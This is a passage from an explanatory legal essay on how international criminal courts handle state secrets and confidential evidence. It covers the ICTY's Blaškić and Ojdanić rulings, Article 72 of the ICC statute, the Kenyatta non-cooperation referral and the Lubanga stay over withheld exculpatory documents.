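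Discounting testimony works less well when a whole subject is closed to questioning. The judges do not hear the questions, so they cannot tell whether the answers would have been harmless or would have destroyed the witness's credibility, and they can only guess how much to discount. Other witnesses can fill in the history of the bombing, but they cannot show that Clark contradicted himself about it.

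Exclusion avoids this guesswork, but the court also loses the reliable parts of the testimony. It puts some pressure on the provider too, because a government that wants its official heard has a reason to ask for fewer conditions. In the Milutinović case, the trial judges left open the possibility of reconsidering if circumstances changed fundamentally, but the prosecution gave up before that happened.

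The alternative the amici proposed in 2003 would probably have been better than either outcome. Milošević could have asked his questions without warning, and an authorized American official in the courtroom could have objected to the ones that threatened a real secret. The judges would have heard each refusal and could have considered it when weighing Clark's evidence. But the United States would have given up its advance control over the subjects, and its official would have had only moments to decide whether to object, when an objection might itself hint at the secret.

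## Who has the last word on a claim of national security

Clark could testify because the United States agreed to let him. When a government offers nothing, the prosecutor or the accused has to ask the judges to compel it. If the government then says that releasing a document would endanger its security, someone must decide whether that is true and whether the trial needs the document anyway. At the ICTY, the judges decided this, but the states that founded the ICC kept most of the decision for themselves.

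### Croatia and the Blaškić subpoenas

The prosecution wanted documents from the Croatian government for its case against General Blaškić. On 15 January 1997 Judge Gabrielle Kirk McDonald issued a *subpoena duces tecum*, a formal demand for documents, to Croatia and to its defence minister, Gojko Šušak. She sent similar demands to Bosnia and to the keeper of the Bosnian Croats' wartime defence archive.

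Croatia answered that it was ready to cooperate on the same terms as other states, but said the tribunal could not subpoena a sovereign state or single out a minister. It also claimed a right to tailor its help to protect its national security, according to the ICTY's *Decision on the Objection of the Republic of Croatia* (1997). Croatia missed the first hearing and attended the second, after which McDonald suspended the subpoena so the two sides could try to settle the matter informally. Croatia then delivered some of the documents. It said that many of the others did not exist or that the request was too vague to find them, and nobody outside the archive could check either statement.

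The accused needed state documents too. In February 1997 Blaškić's lawyers asked for an order requiring Bosnia to produce exculpatory material, and they got one in April.

On 18 July McDonald and two other judges upheld the subpoena and gave Croatia 30 days to comply. Croatia appealed, and five appeals judges ruled on 29 October in the ICTY's *Judgement on the Request of the Republic of Croatia for Review* (1997).

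The judges began with the word "subpoena", which they took to mean an order backed by the threat of a penalty. The tribunal could not threaten a state with a penalty, because its statute gave it no means of enforcement against states and international law does not recognize criminal punishment of a state. It could still issue binding orders to states. Croatia had objected that the tribunal had power only over individuals. The judges agreed that only individuals could stand trial, but pointed to Article 29 of the statute, which requires states to comply with orders to produce evidence. The Security Council had adopted the statute under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind all UN members to restore peace. The duty therefore applied to every member, not only the countries that had fought in the war.

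An order must name specific documents rather than broad categories, briefly explain why they are relevant, not burden the state excessively, and allow enough time. A party that does not know a document's date or author can leave these out if it explains why and identifies the document another way. The judges also wanted both sides to ask a state for voluntary help first.

The tribunal could not issue even a binding order to Šušak. The judges reasoned that an official who acts for a state is its instrument, and that the state alone answers for what he does in that role. They added the practical point that an official cannot obey the tribunal if his government has told him to refuse, and that his government should deal with him if he refuses against its wishes.

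The judges could subpoena private individuals, a category they read broadly. It includes a colonel who, while passing through an area, overhears a general ordering the shelling of civilians, but not a colonel who hears the same order during an official inspection of the front. It also includes an international peacekeeper, whatever he was doing at the time, and an official who defies a government that wants to cooperate but cannot make him obey.

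### Judges who inspect secrets

Croatia's most important argument was that only a state can determine what its security requires. Croatia relied on the *Corfu Channel* case, in which the ICJ asked Britain for naval documents and merely took note when Britain refused on grounds of naval secrecy. The ICTY appeals judges rejected this argument for three reasons.

First, the ICJ had asked for the documents under a provision that did not oblige Britain to produce them, whereas Article 29 is mandatory. The judges also cited disputes before other international bodies in which states had let those bodies read sensitive documents in closed session. Second, Article 29 contains no exception for national security, although the drafters wrote limits elsewhere in the statute, such as the ban on forcing an accused to testify against himself. Third, the trial of a commander may depend on military documents,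 because they record who gave orders to whom and what the commander knew about his subordinates' actions. If a state could withhold such documents just by asserting a security interest, it could in effect decide whether the accused went free. The judges remarked that laws in Australia and New Zealand, which let those governments refuse the tribunal's requests on security grounds, did not seem fully compatible with the statute.

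They accepted that some security concerns are legitimate and suggested how a trial court might deal with them:

- The judges consider whether the state has cooperated in good faith so far.
- The state shows the documents to a single trial judge.
- It supplies its own certified translations, so that the tribunal's translators do not need to see the originals.
- The judge examines the documents in camera and ex parte, and nobody makes a transcript.
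- The judge returns any document that is irrelevant, or whose relevance matters less than a genuine security concern. The tribunal keeps no copy in its files.
- The state may black out parts of the remaining documents if a senior official signs a statement explaining why.
- In exceptional cases, a state acting in good faith may withhold one or two very sensitive documents even from the judge, if they have little relevance to the trial. The responsible minister must sign a statement that he has personally examined the document, summarize it, explain why it is not very relevant, and give the main reasons for withholding it.

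A judge who is not satisfied with the minister's statement can ask for more detail, and if the reasons still do not convince him, he can ask the trial court to declare that the state has broken its duty. But he has to assess the document's relevance from a description written by the government that wants to withhold it. A minister who wanted to hide an incriminating order could describe it as a routine supply matter.

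Judge Adolphus Karibi-Whyte agreed with the result but wanted the whole trial court to inspect the documents, according to the IWPR's *The Appeals Chamber 'Subpoena Decision'* (1997). The majority preferred a single judge because it thought a state would be less afraid of leaks if only one person read its documents. But that judge, who also helps decide the case, may then have read something that neither his colleagues nor the accused have seen, and he would have to disregard it.

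If a state still refused to comply, the tribunal could formally find that it had broken its duty and report this to the Security Council, without recommending a response. Other UN members could also demand compliance, because the state owed this duty to all of them. IWPR considered this the most important new element of the ruling, because a Russian or Chinese veto in the Security Council would no longer end the matter. By then the tribunal had reported states or local authorities to the Council five times and, according to IWPR, had received only lukewarm statements in response.

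The judges cancelled the subpoenas and left the prosecution free to request an order addressed to Croatia alone. The prosecutor, Louise Arbour, immediately said she would, and the trial court issued an order to Croatia on 30 January 1998.

But the archives stayed largely closed until after President Franjo Tuđman died in December 1999. By then the trial was over, and in March 2000 the judges sentenced Blaškić to 45 years in prison. In 2004 the appeals judges, who had a large amount of new evidence, overturned most of his convictions and reduced the sentence to nine years. The trial judges had also made legal errors, so the archives do not account for the whole difference. The tribunal had established its right to inspect Croatia's secrets nearly seven years before the appeal judgment, but it took a change of government for the documents to come out.

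### Rule 54bis

The judges turned the Blaškić approach into a written procedure, Rule 54bis, on 17 November 1999 (IRMCT, *Criteria to be satisfied*). A party that wants an order must identify the documents as far as possible, show that they are relevant and necessary for a fair decision, and explain what reasonable steps it has taken to get the state's help.

The state can object to disclosure only on the ground that disclosure would harm its national security. It can ask the judges to hear the objection in private and to accept some documents with passages blacked out. If the judges issue an order before hearing the state, it can ask them to cancel the order on the same ground. If the judges order production, they can attach conditions to protect the state's security.

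The state also searches its own files. In the Milošević case, ICTY judges said the rule did not let them order a state to give a party physical access to a collection of documents. A party that suspects the state has missed documents therefore can't search the collection itself.

In a 2005 ruling in the dispute over the records of Serbia's defence council, the appeals judges held that a state claiming a national security interest must argue for it, and that the judges must decide whether the claim is justified. Under Rule 70, the provider of the information makes that decision instead. This difference became important when an accused general asked for American intelligence.

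### The intercepts Ojdanić wanted

General Ojdanić, the former Yugoslav chief of staff, believed that NATO countries had recorded his telephone calls during the Kosovo conflict. Any such recordings could show whether he had known about the killing and deportation of Kosovo Albanians or tried to prevent them. He thought the prosecution would attack his and his colleagues' memories as unreliable, and a recording made by his wartime enemy would be much harder to dismiss.

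Trial judges rejected his first request in March 2005 because it was too broad. His second covered calls between 1 January and 20 June 1999 that he made from Belgrade to any of 23 named people, and calls by Yugoslav or Serbian officials that mentioned him. It was limited to calls relevant to four issues in the case, including his knowledge of the crimes. On 17 November 2005 the trial judges ordered the United States, Canada, Iceland, Luxembourg and NATO to produce the material.

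The United States asked for a review. It argued that even an answer without documents would harm its security, because a yes would confirm that it could intercept particular people in particular places, and a no would reveal that it could not or that Yugoslav precautions had worked. It also said it had searched all its holdings and found nothing exculpatory on the four issues.

The ICTY's *Decision on Request of the United States of America for Review* (2006) rejected most of the American objections to the request itself. A party may ask for a category of documents if the state can tell which ones belong to it. Press reports and an expert's statement about NATO interception were enough to support Ojdanić's request. He did not have to prove that the recordings existed, which would often be impossible with secret material. He also did not have to try every other source, as long as he had searched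 diligently or could show that the others were inadequate. The United States could not limit its search to material it considered favourable to him, because his lawyers might find a use for something that looked damaging.

Even so, the appeals judges cancelled the order to the United States on 12 May 2006, for two reasons.

The first was that the United States had repeatedly offered Ojdanić information under Rule 70. He had refused because Rule 70 would let the United States stop him from using it at trial. The trial judges thought his refusal was reasonable, but the appeals judges did not. They held that a state offering material on confidential terms is still cooperating, and that an accused cannot demand a binding order simply because he dislikes the terms. They pointed out that a state might later agree to let him use some of the material in court.

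The second reason concerned intelligence the United States had received from other governments. The trial judges had held that a state must produce whatever it possesses, regardless of who collected it. The United States relied on the *originator principle*, under which the government that first obtained information keeps control over its release even after sharing it. The appeals judges found it logical that other countries would share less with the United States if it released their intelligence without permission, and they did not think protective measures could prevent that harm. They therefore concluded that an order should leave out information the United States did not own. Ojdanić could ask the countries that did own it, and the trial judges had already sent orders to several of them.

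This makes the originator principle less damaging to the accused than it first appears, provided he can work out which country made the recording. Article 29 bound every UN member, so he could seek the recording from that country. But if he knows only that the United States has a transcript, he may not know which country to ask, and the United States may refuse to tell him.

NATO won a separate ruling on 15 May. It had argued that it could not gather intelligence itself and that any such material in its files remained under its members' control, according to the IWPR's *Appeals Chamber Rules on Ojdanic Documents* (2006). The appeals judges agreed that NATO should not have to hand over the records. But they decided that the tribunal could send binding orders to international organizations, even though Rule 54bis mentions only states. Otherwise, they reasoned, governments acting together could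 avoid a duty that applied to each of them individually. The IRMCT's *Applicability to NATO as an international organisation* reproduces this part of the ruling.

The American ruling gives states a way around Rule 54bis. A government that expects a binding order can offer the same documents under Rule 70, and if the accused accepts, the government decides whether they can be used as evidence at trial. The ICTY appeals judges warned states not to use Rule 70 as a blanket right to withhold documents. They suggested that if a provider refused consent, the accused could show the material to the judges in private and explain why he needed it. The judges could not force the provider to release it, but they could take other measures to keep the trial fair. This remedy only helps an accused who already has the document. If the United States had offered Ojdanić a summary and kept the recordings, he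 could have shown the judges only the summary.

Jacob Katz Cogan, an American law professor, was more sympathetic to the governments. Cogan (2007), in *Cooperation with international tribunals*, saw the request as *graymail*, a tactic in which an accused demands state secrets so that the authorities must either reveal them or drop the case. Ojdanić's lawyer, Peter Robinson, had told American officials that he expected his request to create tension between their secrets and his client's rights. He had also written a novel in which a defence lawyer explains this strategy to a Serbian client who shares Ojdanić's first name, Dragoljub. Cogan would apply Rule 54bis more strictly when the material is more sensitive.

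The recordings could be relevant even though Robinson may well have hoped to put pressure on the prosecution. If Ojdanić had told a subordinate to stop the deportations, a recording of that order would have been among the best evidence available. A strict test would block honest requests as well as tactical ones, because an accused usually cannot describe a secret recording in detail.

The appeals judges invited the two sides to resume negotiations, and by August Ojdanić had made a Rule 70 request to the United States, NATO and Clark. In 2009 the trial judges convicted him of aiding and abetting deportation and forcible transfer and sentenced him to 15 years.

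### The ICC's answer

Governments finished negotiating the ICC treaty in July 1998, less than nine months after the Blaškić judgment. They did not give the new court the same power over their secrets. Article 72 of the treaty sets out the rules that apply instead.

Paragraph 1 covers any case in which a state believes that disclosing its information would harm its national security. The state's opinion is enough to start the procedure. Paragraph 2 covers people who refuse to give evidence on security grounds or who refer the question to a government. In these cases the state must confirm that it shares the person's concern, so a retired general, for example, could not invoke the paragraph on his own.

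Paragraph 3 preserves the confidentiality agreements that a prosecutor makes under Article 54(3)(e) and the separate rule in Article 73 on information from third parties. Paragraph 4 lets a state intervene when it learns that someone is about to disclose its information, even if the court has not asked it for anything. For example, a state might discover that a former officer has given the prosecutor a copy of a classified map.

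Under paragraph 5, the state must take all reasonable steps to find a solution with the prosecutor, the defence or the judges. They might narrow the request, ask the judges whether the information is relevant, or look for it elsewhere. They might also agree on a summary, a redacted copy or a closed hearing.

If none of this works, paragraph 6 requires the state to give specific reasons for its refusal, unless describing them would itself harm its security. This exception is hard to avoid, since a detailed explanation of why a recording is secret may reveal how the state made it. But it may leave the judges with the least information about the claims that are hardest to check.

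Under paragraph 7, the court can go further only if the judges decide that the evidence is relevant and necessary to establish guilt or innocence. A document that would only help investigators find a witness will probably fail this test. If the evidence passes, the court's powers depend on how the court came to need it.

If the court asks a member state for a document and the state refuses on security grounds, the judges cannot order the state to produce it. They can request more consultations, including in camera and ex parte hearings. If they conclude that the refusal breaches the state's duties under the treaty, they can refer the matter to other governments. Whether or not they refer it, they can infer whether a disputed fact is true. The same limits apply when a person refuses to give evidence and the state supports the refusal under paragraph 2.

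In all other situations, the judges can order disclosure. They can order disclosure of the classified map, for example, because the prosecutor already has it and the court does not need the state to hand it over. So the ICC treaty gives a state the final decision mainly over documents it still controls.

Article 93(4) allows a member to refuse a request for assistance only if the request concerns documents or evidence relating to its national security. If a member breaches its duty to cooperate and thereby prevents the court from doing its work, Article 87(7) allows the judges to make a formal finding and refer the matter to the Assembly of States Parties, where the court's members meet, or to the Security Council if the Council sent the court the case.

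Article 73 of the ICC's statute contains the originator principle, which the ICTY judges adopted in 2006 without equivalent text in their own rules. Cogan points out that the two courts reached the same result. But the principle matters more at the ICC, where a non-member state's refusal is final. At the ICTY, the accused could ask for an order against a government that refused.

Nobody can tell from the public record how often states have invoked Article 72, because a state may raise a concern privately and settle it under paragraph 5 by providing a summary, without any public ruling. The best-known ICC dispute over secret information, in the Lubanga trial, arose from the prosecutor's agreements under Article 54(3)(e), not from a state's refusal under Article 72. A lack of published rulings could mean that the consultations work well, that prosecutors avoid asking for sensitive documents,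 or that prosecutors obtain such documents on confidential terms.

### One logbook in two courts

Suppose a general is on trial for failing to stop his troops from killing villagers. He says he learned of the killings a week later. The defence ministry has the logbook from his headquarters, which records every call he received on the night of the killings. The ministry refuses to release those pages because they also list the radio frequencies on which the army was listening to a neighbouring country.

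The ICTY and the ICC would probably both look for the same compromise first. The ministry could black out the frequencies and hand over the list of calls. If the ministry agreed, the general's trial would go ahead in much the same way at either court.

The difference appears if the ministry refuses to release any part of the logbook. Under the Blaškić procedure, it would normally have to show the book to a judge. He could see that the frequencies were in one column and the calls in another, and the trial court could order the ministry to produce the pages with the frequencies removed. If the ministry disobeyed, the tribunal would report it to the Security Council. If the judge instead decided that the log contained little about the general and that the security risk was real, he would return it.

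ICC judges could ask the ministry to explain itself in a closed hearing, but the ministry could decline to bring the logbook. The judges would then have to decide whether the logbook was necessary without reading it. They could refer the state to the Assembly of States Parties and draw an inference about the calls, but they could not order the ministry to produce the pages.

If a clerk had photocopied the log and given the copy to the prosecutor, the ICC judges could order disclosure despite the ministry's objection. If an ally had supplied some of the entries, the ICTY would leave them out of its order and turn to the ally for them. The ICC would expect the ministry to ask the ally for consent, and if the ally was not a member of the court, the ICC would have to accept a refusal.

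### What a referral achieved in the Kenyatta case

The ICC's strongest response to a state that wrongly withholds documents is a referral under Article 87(7). The case against Uhuru Kenyatta shows how little this may achieve. The prosecutor accused him of crimes against humanity in the violence that followed Kenya's December 2007 election. He denied the charges and became president in 2013, while the case was pending, so the prosecutor depended on his government for evidence.

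The prosecutor of the International Criminal Court wanted records of Uhuru Kenyatta's finances, property and telephone calls, partly to find out whether he had paid for the violence that followed Kenya's 2007 election. Kenya handed over only part of what she asked for. In November 2013 she asked the judges to find that Kenya had failed to cooperate. The judges postponed the trial in March 2014 to give Kenya more time, but the remaining records did not arrive.

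On 3 December 2014 the trial judges found that Kenya had not met the standard of good-faith cooperation. They still declined to refer Kenya to the Assembly, partly because they doubted that the missing records would save the prosecution's case and partly because they thought the prosecutor had not pursued the records diligently enough. The prosecutor withdrew the charges two days later.

She appealed against the refusal to refer Kenya, and in August 2015 the appeals judges sent the question back. They found that the trial judges had been inconsistent in assessing the evidence and the prosecutor's conduct, and had not considered whether the court had any other way of obtaining Kenya's cooperation. The trial judges referred Kenya to the Assembly on 19 September 2016, 21 months after the charges were withdrawn.

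The Assembly can discuss a member's conduct and put diplomatic pressure on it, but it cannot seize bank records. The referral did not revive the case, and the prosecutor's office ended its investigation in Kenya in 2023.

Kenya disputed whether the requests were specific and relevant enough and what procedures its own law required. The litigation was not about national security, so it did not test Article 72. But a referral under Article 72 would go through the same Assembly, and a state with a plausible security claim would probably face less criticism there than Kenya did.

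### Would states stop sharing?

The argument for letting judges inspect secrets is that a state which may be responsible for a crime should not be the only one to decide whether its documents about that crime are too sensitive for a court. A judge who finds a real danger can return the document without disclosing it. The prospect of inspection may also discourage weak claims, because a minister who has to sign a statement about a document he has read takes a greater risk than an official who sends a letter mentioning national security.

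Governments reply that a judge may not recognize which information is dangerous to disclose. The time of an intercepted call might look harmless, but an enemy could use it to work out which satellite was overhead. The United States argued in the Ojdanić case that an outsider who had its information was badly placed to judge the damage from disclosing it. There was also a legal obstacle that a private hearing before a single judge does not remove. According to Cogan, the United States could not give its intelligence even to the ICTY's judges, because they lacked security clearances.

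The governments' strongest argument is that a state might not cooperate at all if doing so could lead to an order for its most sensitive files. The court would then lose the leads and witnesses it gets under Rule 70, and might not gain the secret files either.

The evidence for this prediction is thin. The prediction came mainly from governments that wanted to avoid an order, and the appeals judges accepted the American version because it sounded logical. The behaviour of other NATO members suggests that a formal request does not always end cooperation. Ojdanić conceded that the United Kingdom had complied with his requests, and he said Canada had produced three documents after the trial judges' order, as Cogan notes. But a government may release three harmless documents and still refuse to hand over a recording, so these examples do not show that the United States was bluffing.

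The threat also matters more from some states than from others. Croatia had been involved in the conflict itself, rather than volunteering intelligence about it from outside, and the prosecution wanted its files for that reason. If Croatia became less willing to share in future, the tribunal would lose little that it could not already demand. The appeals judges expected most orders to go to the countries that had fought in Yugoslavia, and Cogan's examples are orders to Bosnia, Croatia, and Serbia and Montenegro. For such states, the case for letting judges inspect the documents is strong.

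A distant country that happened to pick up a radio message is in a different position, and it makes sense to let it control what it gives. It has no stake in the verdict, and the court might never have known about the message if the country had not mentioned it. If the judges used its offer as a reason to demand more, other countries would have good reason to say nothing.

The United States fitted neither description in the Ojdanić case. It had helped to bomb the army Ojdanić commanded, and it supplied information and an important witness to prosecutors at the same tribunal. When he asked for its recordings, it offered him material on terms that would let it decide what he could use. The ICC would have even less power over a government in that position. Its judges could not order the government to produce a recording, or refer it to anyone for refusing, unless it had agreed to cooperate or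 the Security Council had required it to.

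## Secret material that could help the accused

General Ojdanić wanted recordings that a foreign government held, whereas the lawyers for Thomas Lubanga, the first person to stand trial at the ICC, wanted documents already in the prosecutor's files. The prosecutor withheld the documents because he had promised secrecy to the organisations that supplied them.

Article 67(2) of the ICC treaty requires the prosecutor to disclose evidence that could help the accused, and the court decides in case of doubt. But Article 54(3)(e) lets the prosecutor promise to keep a document secret if it is used only as a lead to new evidence. If that document turns out to help the accused, the prosecutor has to break either the promise of secrecy or the duty to disclose.

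Lubanga had led a militia in Ituri, a district in the north-east of the Democratic Republic of Congo. The prosecutor, Luis Moreno-Ocampo, charged him with recruiting child soldiers and using them in the fighting of 2002 and 2003.

### How the documents accumulated

Fighting continued in Congo while Moreno-Ocampo investigated. UN peacekeepers and humanitarian organisations had staff there who had written many reports. An agreement between the court and the UN let him accept UN documents on condition that nobody else, including the court's judges, saw them without the UN's consent. A second agreement, with the peacekeeping mission, applied this condition to every document from the mission unless a senior UN official said otherwise in writing.

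The prosecution told the judges it could not have opened the Congo investigation without this material, and could not have asked the UN for particular items before seeing what the UN had. It expected to get permission later for whatever it needed, and in October 2007 it described the UN as "very well-prepared to lift the restrictions".

Lubanga's lawyers counted about 8,000 secret documents in his case. They said confidentiality agreements covered about 55 percent of everything the prosecutor had collected on Congo. The International Criminal Court's appeals judges recorded that the lawyers believed the prosecutor did not dispute this figure. The lawyers also said one of the secret documents had been public all along.

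The dispute concerned a much smaller group of documents. According to the ICC's *Decision on the consequences of non-disclosure of exculpatory materials* (2008), on 10 June 2008 the prosecution had 207 documents that might help the defence but could not be handed over. About 95 were potentially exculpatory. The other 112 mattered to preparing the defence without necessarily pointing to innocence. The UN had supplied 156 of the 207, which is why some accounts of the case mention 156 documents and others more than 200.

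### The judges ask to read them

The trial judges had set a deadline of December 2007 for disclosing exculpatory material and then postponed the trial, finally to 23 June 2008. On 3 April they ordered the prosecution to show them the undisclosed documents, but the prosecution replied that the providers did not consent. The judges then asked for a description of each document and the prosecution's reason for thinking it did not help Lubanga, but the prosecution said it could not supply that either.

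On 6 May the prosecution suggested that the providers might let the judges see the documents if they promised not to pass them on. The judges promised the same day, but the UN still refused. Other providers let the judges see 32 documents with identifying details blacked out. Two weeks before the trial, the UN released two documents to the defence and offered to explore ways of giving the judges "elements of information" from 33 more. The judges objected that they would then depend on the prosecution's opinion of what was exculpatory.

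The prosecution asked them to rely on that opinion anyway. It said it had given the defence similar evidence from other sources, and that none of the secret documents would change the verdict. Even an honest prosecutor may be wrong about this. Suppose a peacekeeper reported that one of Lubanga's commanders had ignored an order to send children home. A prosecutor who believes Lubanga controlled his troops may see an isolated lapse, while a defence lawyer who knows of two similar incidents may see a pattern.

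### Why the judges halted the trial

On 13 June 2008 the trial judges imposed a *stay*, an order that suspends the proceedings. They gave three reasons.

The judges found first that the prosecutor's use of Article 54(3)(e) was "a wholesale and serious abuse" of the article. At the hearing on 6 May, the presiding judge, Adrian Fulford, had asked whether the agreements covered only material meant as leads. "Not at all," the prosecution answered. It said it had wanted the documents quickly so that it could pick out the ones to use at trial and then ask for permission. After a break, it said it had sought only leads. The judges did not believe this, because the prosecution had given the first explanation repeatedly since October 2007, according to the ICC's *Decision on the Prosecution's Application for Leave to Appeal* (2008).

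Second, the prosecutor was therefore withholding a significant body of exculpatory evidence from Lubanga, which hampered his defence. The judges doubted that similar evidence could ever make up for a withheld document, since the accused has a right to both.

Third, the ICC judges could not tell whether the trial would be fair without the documents. They relied on two European Court of Human Rights judgments from 2000. In *Rowe and Davis v. United Kingdom*, the court found a trial unfair because the prosecution had withheld evidence without first showing it to the trial judge. In *Jasper v. United Kingdom*, it accepted the withholding of evidence, partly because the trial judge had kept the need for disclosure under review throughout. So a court may sometimes keep evidence from the accused, but the judge has to see it. The ICC judges added that they would also decide the verdict, and so were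 well placed to know what might affect it.

The judges halted the trial without needing to find that the prosecutor had acted in bad faith, and they accepted that the UN and the other providers had acted in good faith. They wrote that they did so "with great reluctance", since the victims would lose their chance to be heard. But the trial was ten days away and they saw no prospect of getting the documents. They thought it wrong to begin a trial they already expected to be unfair.

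### The offers between July and November

On 2 July the trial judges ordered Lubanga's release as "the logical consequence" of the stay, according to the court's press release in International Law Reporter's *ICC* (2008). He remained in custody while the prosecutor appealed. The judges also explained that they had declined to confer privately with a provider because any discussion of the documents' contents had to take place in a hearing, with an official record, and talks about a possible solution should normally include the defence.

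The UN now offered much more. The ICC's *Decision on the Prosecution's Application to Lift the Stay of Proceedings* (2008) reports that by the end of August the UN had agreed that the defence could have 53 documents in full and 83 with passages blacked out, and was still reviewing 16. The trial judges could read everything and take notes. Until the appeals judges accepted the same conditions, however, the trial judges would have to return the withheld material after reading it and remove any quotation or paraphrase of it from their notes. If they decided that Lubanga needed a withheld document, the UN would at first agree only to a summary.

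The remaining documents came from six non-governmental organisations. All six let the trial judges read their documents in full, but refused to be identified to the defence. Only one had agreed to give the defence summaries or redacted copies if the judges thought it necessary.

The judges refused to lift the stay on 3 September. They needed to keep the documents for the whole trial, because a document's importance can change as witnesses testify. The peacekeeper's report about the ignored order might seem minor until a witness swears that every commander obeyed Lubanga. To check the trial judges' decision, the appeals judges also needed to read an uncensored version of it and the same documents. The trial judges had no assurance that the defence would receive enough material, even if they ruled that it should.

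By mid-October the providers had agreed to give the trial judges and the appeals judges "complete and unfettered access". The prosecutor then tried to withdraw the parts of his appeal about his use of the article. The appeals judges ruled on them anyway, because his misuse of it was one of the grounds for the stay.

On 21 October 2008 the appeals judges upheld the stay. They considered only what the trial judges had known on 13 June, when the UN had released two of its 156 documents and had made no concrete offer on 121 of the rest. The prosecutor argued that the trial judges should have tried milder steps first, such as accepting summaries or postponing the trial. The appeals judges replied that nobody could tell whether substitutes were good enough without seeing the originals. If the trial had gone ahead, they wrote, "there would always have been a lurking doubt" about whether the documents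 would have changed its course.

The stay was conditional, so the trial judges could lift it if a fair trial became possible. They also had to review it periodically and make it permanent if too much time had passed. In a separate judgment the same day, the appeals judges overturned the release order. JURIST's *ICC keeps Congo ex-militia leader Lubanga, but declines to lift stay* (2008) reported that release was not the "inevitable consequence" of a conditional stay. The trial judges had to reconsider release in light of all the circumstances.

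The trial judges lifted the stay on 18 November, after reading each document. The trial opened on 26 January 2009, seven months late.

### What happens when a provider refuses

The October judgment set out a procedure for secret documents that may help the accused:

1. The prosecutor gives the material to the judges. They must respect the promise of secrecy.
2. In an ex parte hearing with the prosecutor, the judges decide whether he would have had to disclose the material if he had not received it in confidence.
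3. If so, he tells the provider about the ruling and asks for its consent.
4. If the provider refuses, the judges cannot order disclosure. They decide whether counterbalancing measures can still make the trial fair.

A *counterbalancing measure* is a step that makes up for evidence a party cannot see. The prosecutor had listed several: finding similar exculpatory evidence elsewhere, summarizing the document, admitting the facts in it, or changing or dropping the charge. His office also suggested that the judges could draw inferences in Lubanga's favour.

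In the example of the ignored order, the prosecutor could formally admit that the commander had disobeyed Lubanga on a certain date. The defence would no longer have to prove it, and nobody would learn who wrote the report. But the defence could not find the author and ask whether other commanders had done the same. An admission works best when the document matters for one fact, and less well when it might lead to other evidence.

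The appeals judges were more open to substitutes than the trial judges had been. They thought similar evidence might sometimes be enough, and that substitutes were most likely to work for a small number of documents. With more than 200 documents, the judges would have to compare each summary or admission with its original, then consider the combined effect of everything the defence still could not see.

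The provider keeps its veto under this procedure, but if it uses the veto and no measure is adequate, the prosecutor may have to drop the charge or the judges may have to stop the trial. A provider that wants a conviction therefore has a reason to reconsider its veto.

### What the documents contained

The prosecution described the documents to the judges by category and said that some could not affect the verdict. These included reports that children had joined the militia voluntarily or been sent by their parents, which is no defence because the treaty also forbids enlisting child volunteers. Others concerned rival groups' use of child soldiers, Lubanga's good deeds, and his militia's aim of pacifying Ituri.

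The prosecution accepted that other categories of material could in principle affect the verdict. Some documents indicated that Lubanga had tried to demobilise child soldiers, that he had too little command over the people who committed the crimes, or that Uganda, Rwanda and other countries controlled his militia. Others suggested a mental condition, intoxication, duress or self-defence. The prosecution insisted that none of this material would in fact matter. The appeals judges answered that evidence of insufficient command, for example, could be fundamental to deciding guilt.

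Lubanga's lawyers probably got most of the documents in some form, with parts missing, but accounts differ. AMICC's *Lubanga trial to resume after appeals* (2010) reported that he did receive the relevant material. In *Stay Lifted in the Lubanga Trial* (2008), on the law blog Opinio Juris, an observer who had attended the hearing said the defence would get everything, "seemingly without restriction". Another commentator doubted this, because the judges had mentioned that some passages might have to stay blacked out. A case note on the judges' written reasons, *Reasons for oral decision lifting the stay of proceedings* (2012), lists among the main issues how to keep the trial fair if exculpatory material stays undisclosed.

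### The second stay and the verdict

The trial judges halted the trial again on 8 July 2010, this time because the prosecution had not obeyed their order to tell the defence the identity of an intermediary, a local person who helps investigators reach witnesses. In October the appeals judges reversed this stay because the trial judges should first have imposed sanctions on the prosecutor, according to International Justice Monitor (2010). Sanctions made sense in 2010 because the prosecution had the name and was resisting an order to reveal it. In 2008 the prosecutor had needed the UN's consent, which sanctions could not have provided.

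The defence later asked the judges to end the trial permanently, alleging that some prosecution witnesses were corrupt. The judges refused. They convicted Lubanga in March 2012 and sentenced him to 14 years in prison that July. The conviction suggests that no document he received was decisive, but nobody could have known that in June 2008.

### Later agreements

The same problem arose in another Congo case, which concerned an attack on one village on a single day. On 2 June 2008, before the first stay in Lubanga's case, Judge Sylvia Steiner noted that the prosecutor had collected 1,632 documents for it under Article 54(3)(e). She concluded that he was using the article extensively to gather documents, rather than only in exceptional situations.

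The October judgment required him to change this practice. Before accepting a document in confidence, he must consider what it is likely to contain and whether it might help an accused, and then agree on suitable terms. The appeals judges found the peacekeeping mission's blanket clause inappropriate, but they left the main UN agreement in place because it allowed him to keep documents from the judges without requiring him to.

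It is harder to establish how far his office reduced its use of secret documents, but disputes about them continued. In October 2012, judges considering a request to halt a Darfur case had to deal with documents obtained under Article 54(3)(e) (ICC, 2012).

### Fairness and the supply of information

The best evidence in favour of the trial judges is that the providers changed their position during 2008. The prosecution had been negotiating with them since 2007, and in May the UN would not let the judges read its documents even under a promise of secrecy. Four months after the stay, the judges had access to everything. They had the final say on whether the trial could continue, but not on what the defence received, because the October judgment left the provider free to refuse disclosure. Opinio Juris therefore went too far when it suggested that the outcome would leave no doubt that the judges,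 and not the prosecutor, had the final say on disclosure.

The prosecutor feared that after the ruling, organisations with staff in a war zone might share less information with the court because they could not count on secrecy. He also argued that Lubanga, the accused, had lost nothing. Without promises of secrecy, the prosecutor would never have obtained the documents, and exculpatory reports left in a UN archive could not have helped the defence.

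Lubanga's lawyers replied that the prosecutor had never shown that secrecy was the only way to get the material, and that no provider had given specific reasons for secrecy. The blanket clause supports their point, because it covered documents whether or not anyone had a reason to keep them secret. The argument that the accused lost nothing is also incomplete, because the prosecution could use the whole collection to find witnesses and plan its case while the defence saw only the parts that providers released.

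The delay also did harm. Anneke van Woudenberg of Human Rights Watch told IWPR that Lubanga's supporters in Congo were using the legal dispute to claim he was innocent, and that some people believed them.

The Lubanga case cannot show whether providers became more reluctant to share documents, because they had handed theirs over before the judges intervened. If an aid organisation later withheld a report, the court would probably never know the report existed. But the ruling places a fairly light burden on such an organisation, which must let a few judges read its documents and can still stop the accused from seeing them. The prosecutor could have explained this to each provider before accepting anything, and he would then have known at the start of the investigation which documents he could not show to a judge.

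## What a court may conclude from withheld documents

In the Lubanga case, the providers eventually agreed to let the judges read every document before the trial opened. Governments do not always agree. In a lawsuit between two states, the judges cannot easily halt the case until they do, because the state withholding its documents would then escape judgment. The judges therefore have to decide without some of the evidence, and work out whether they can infer anything from the refusal.

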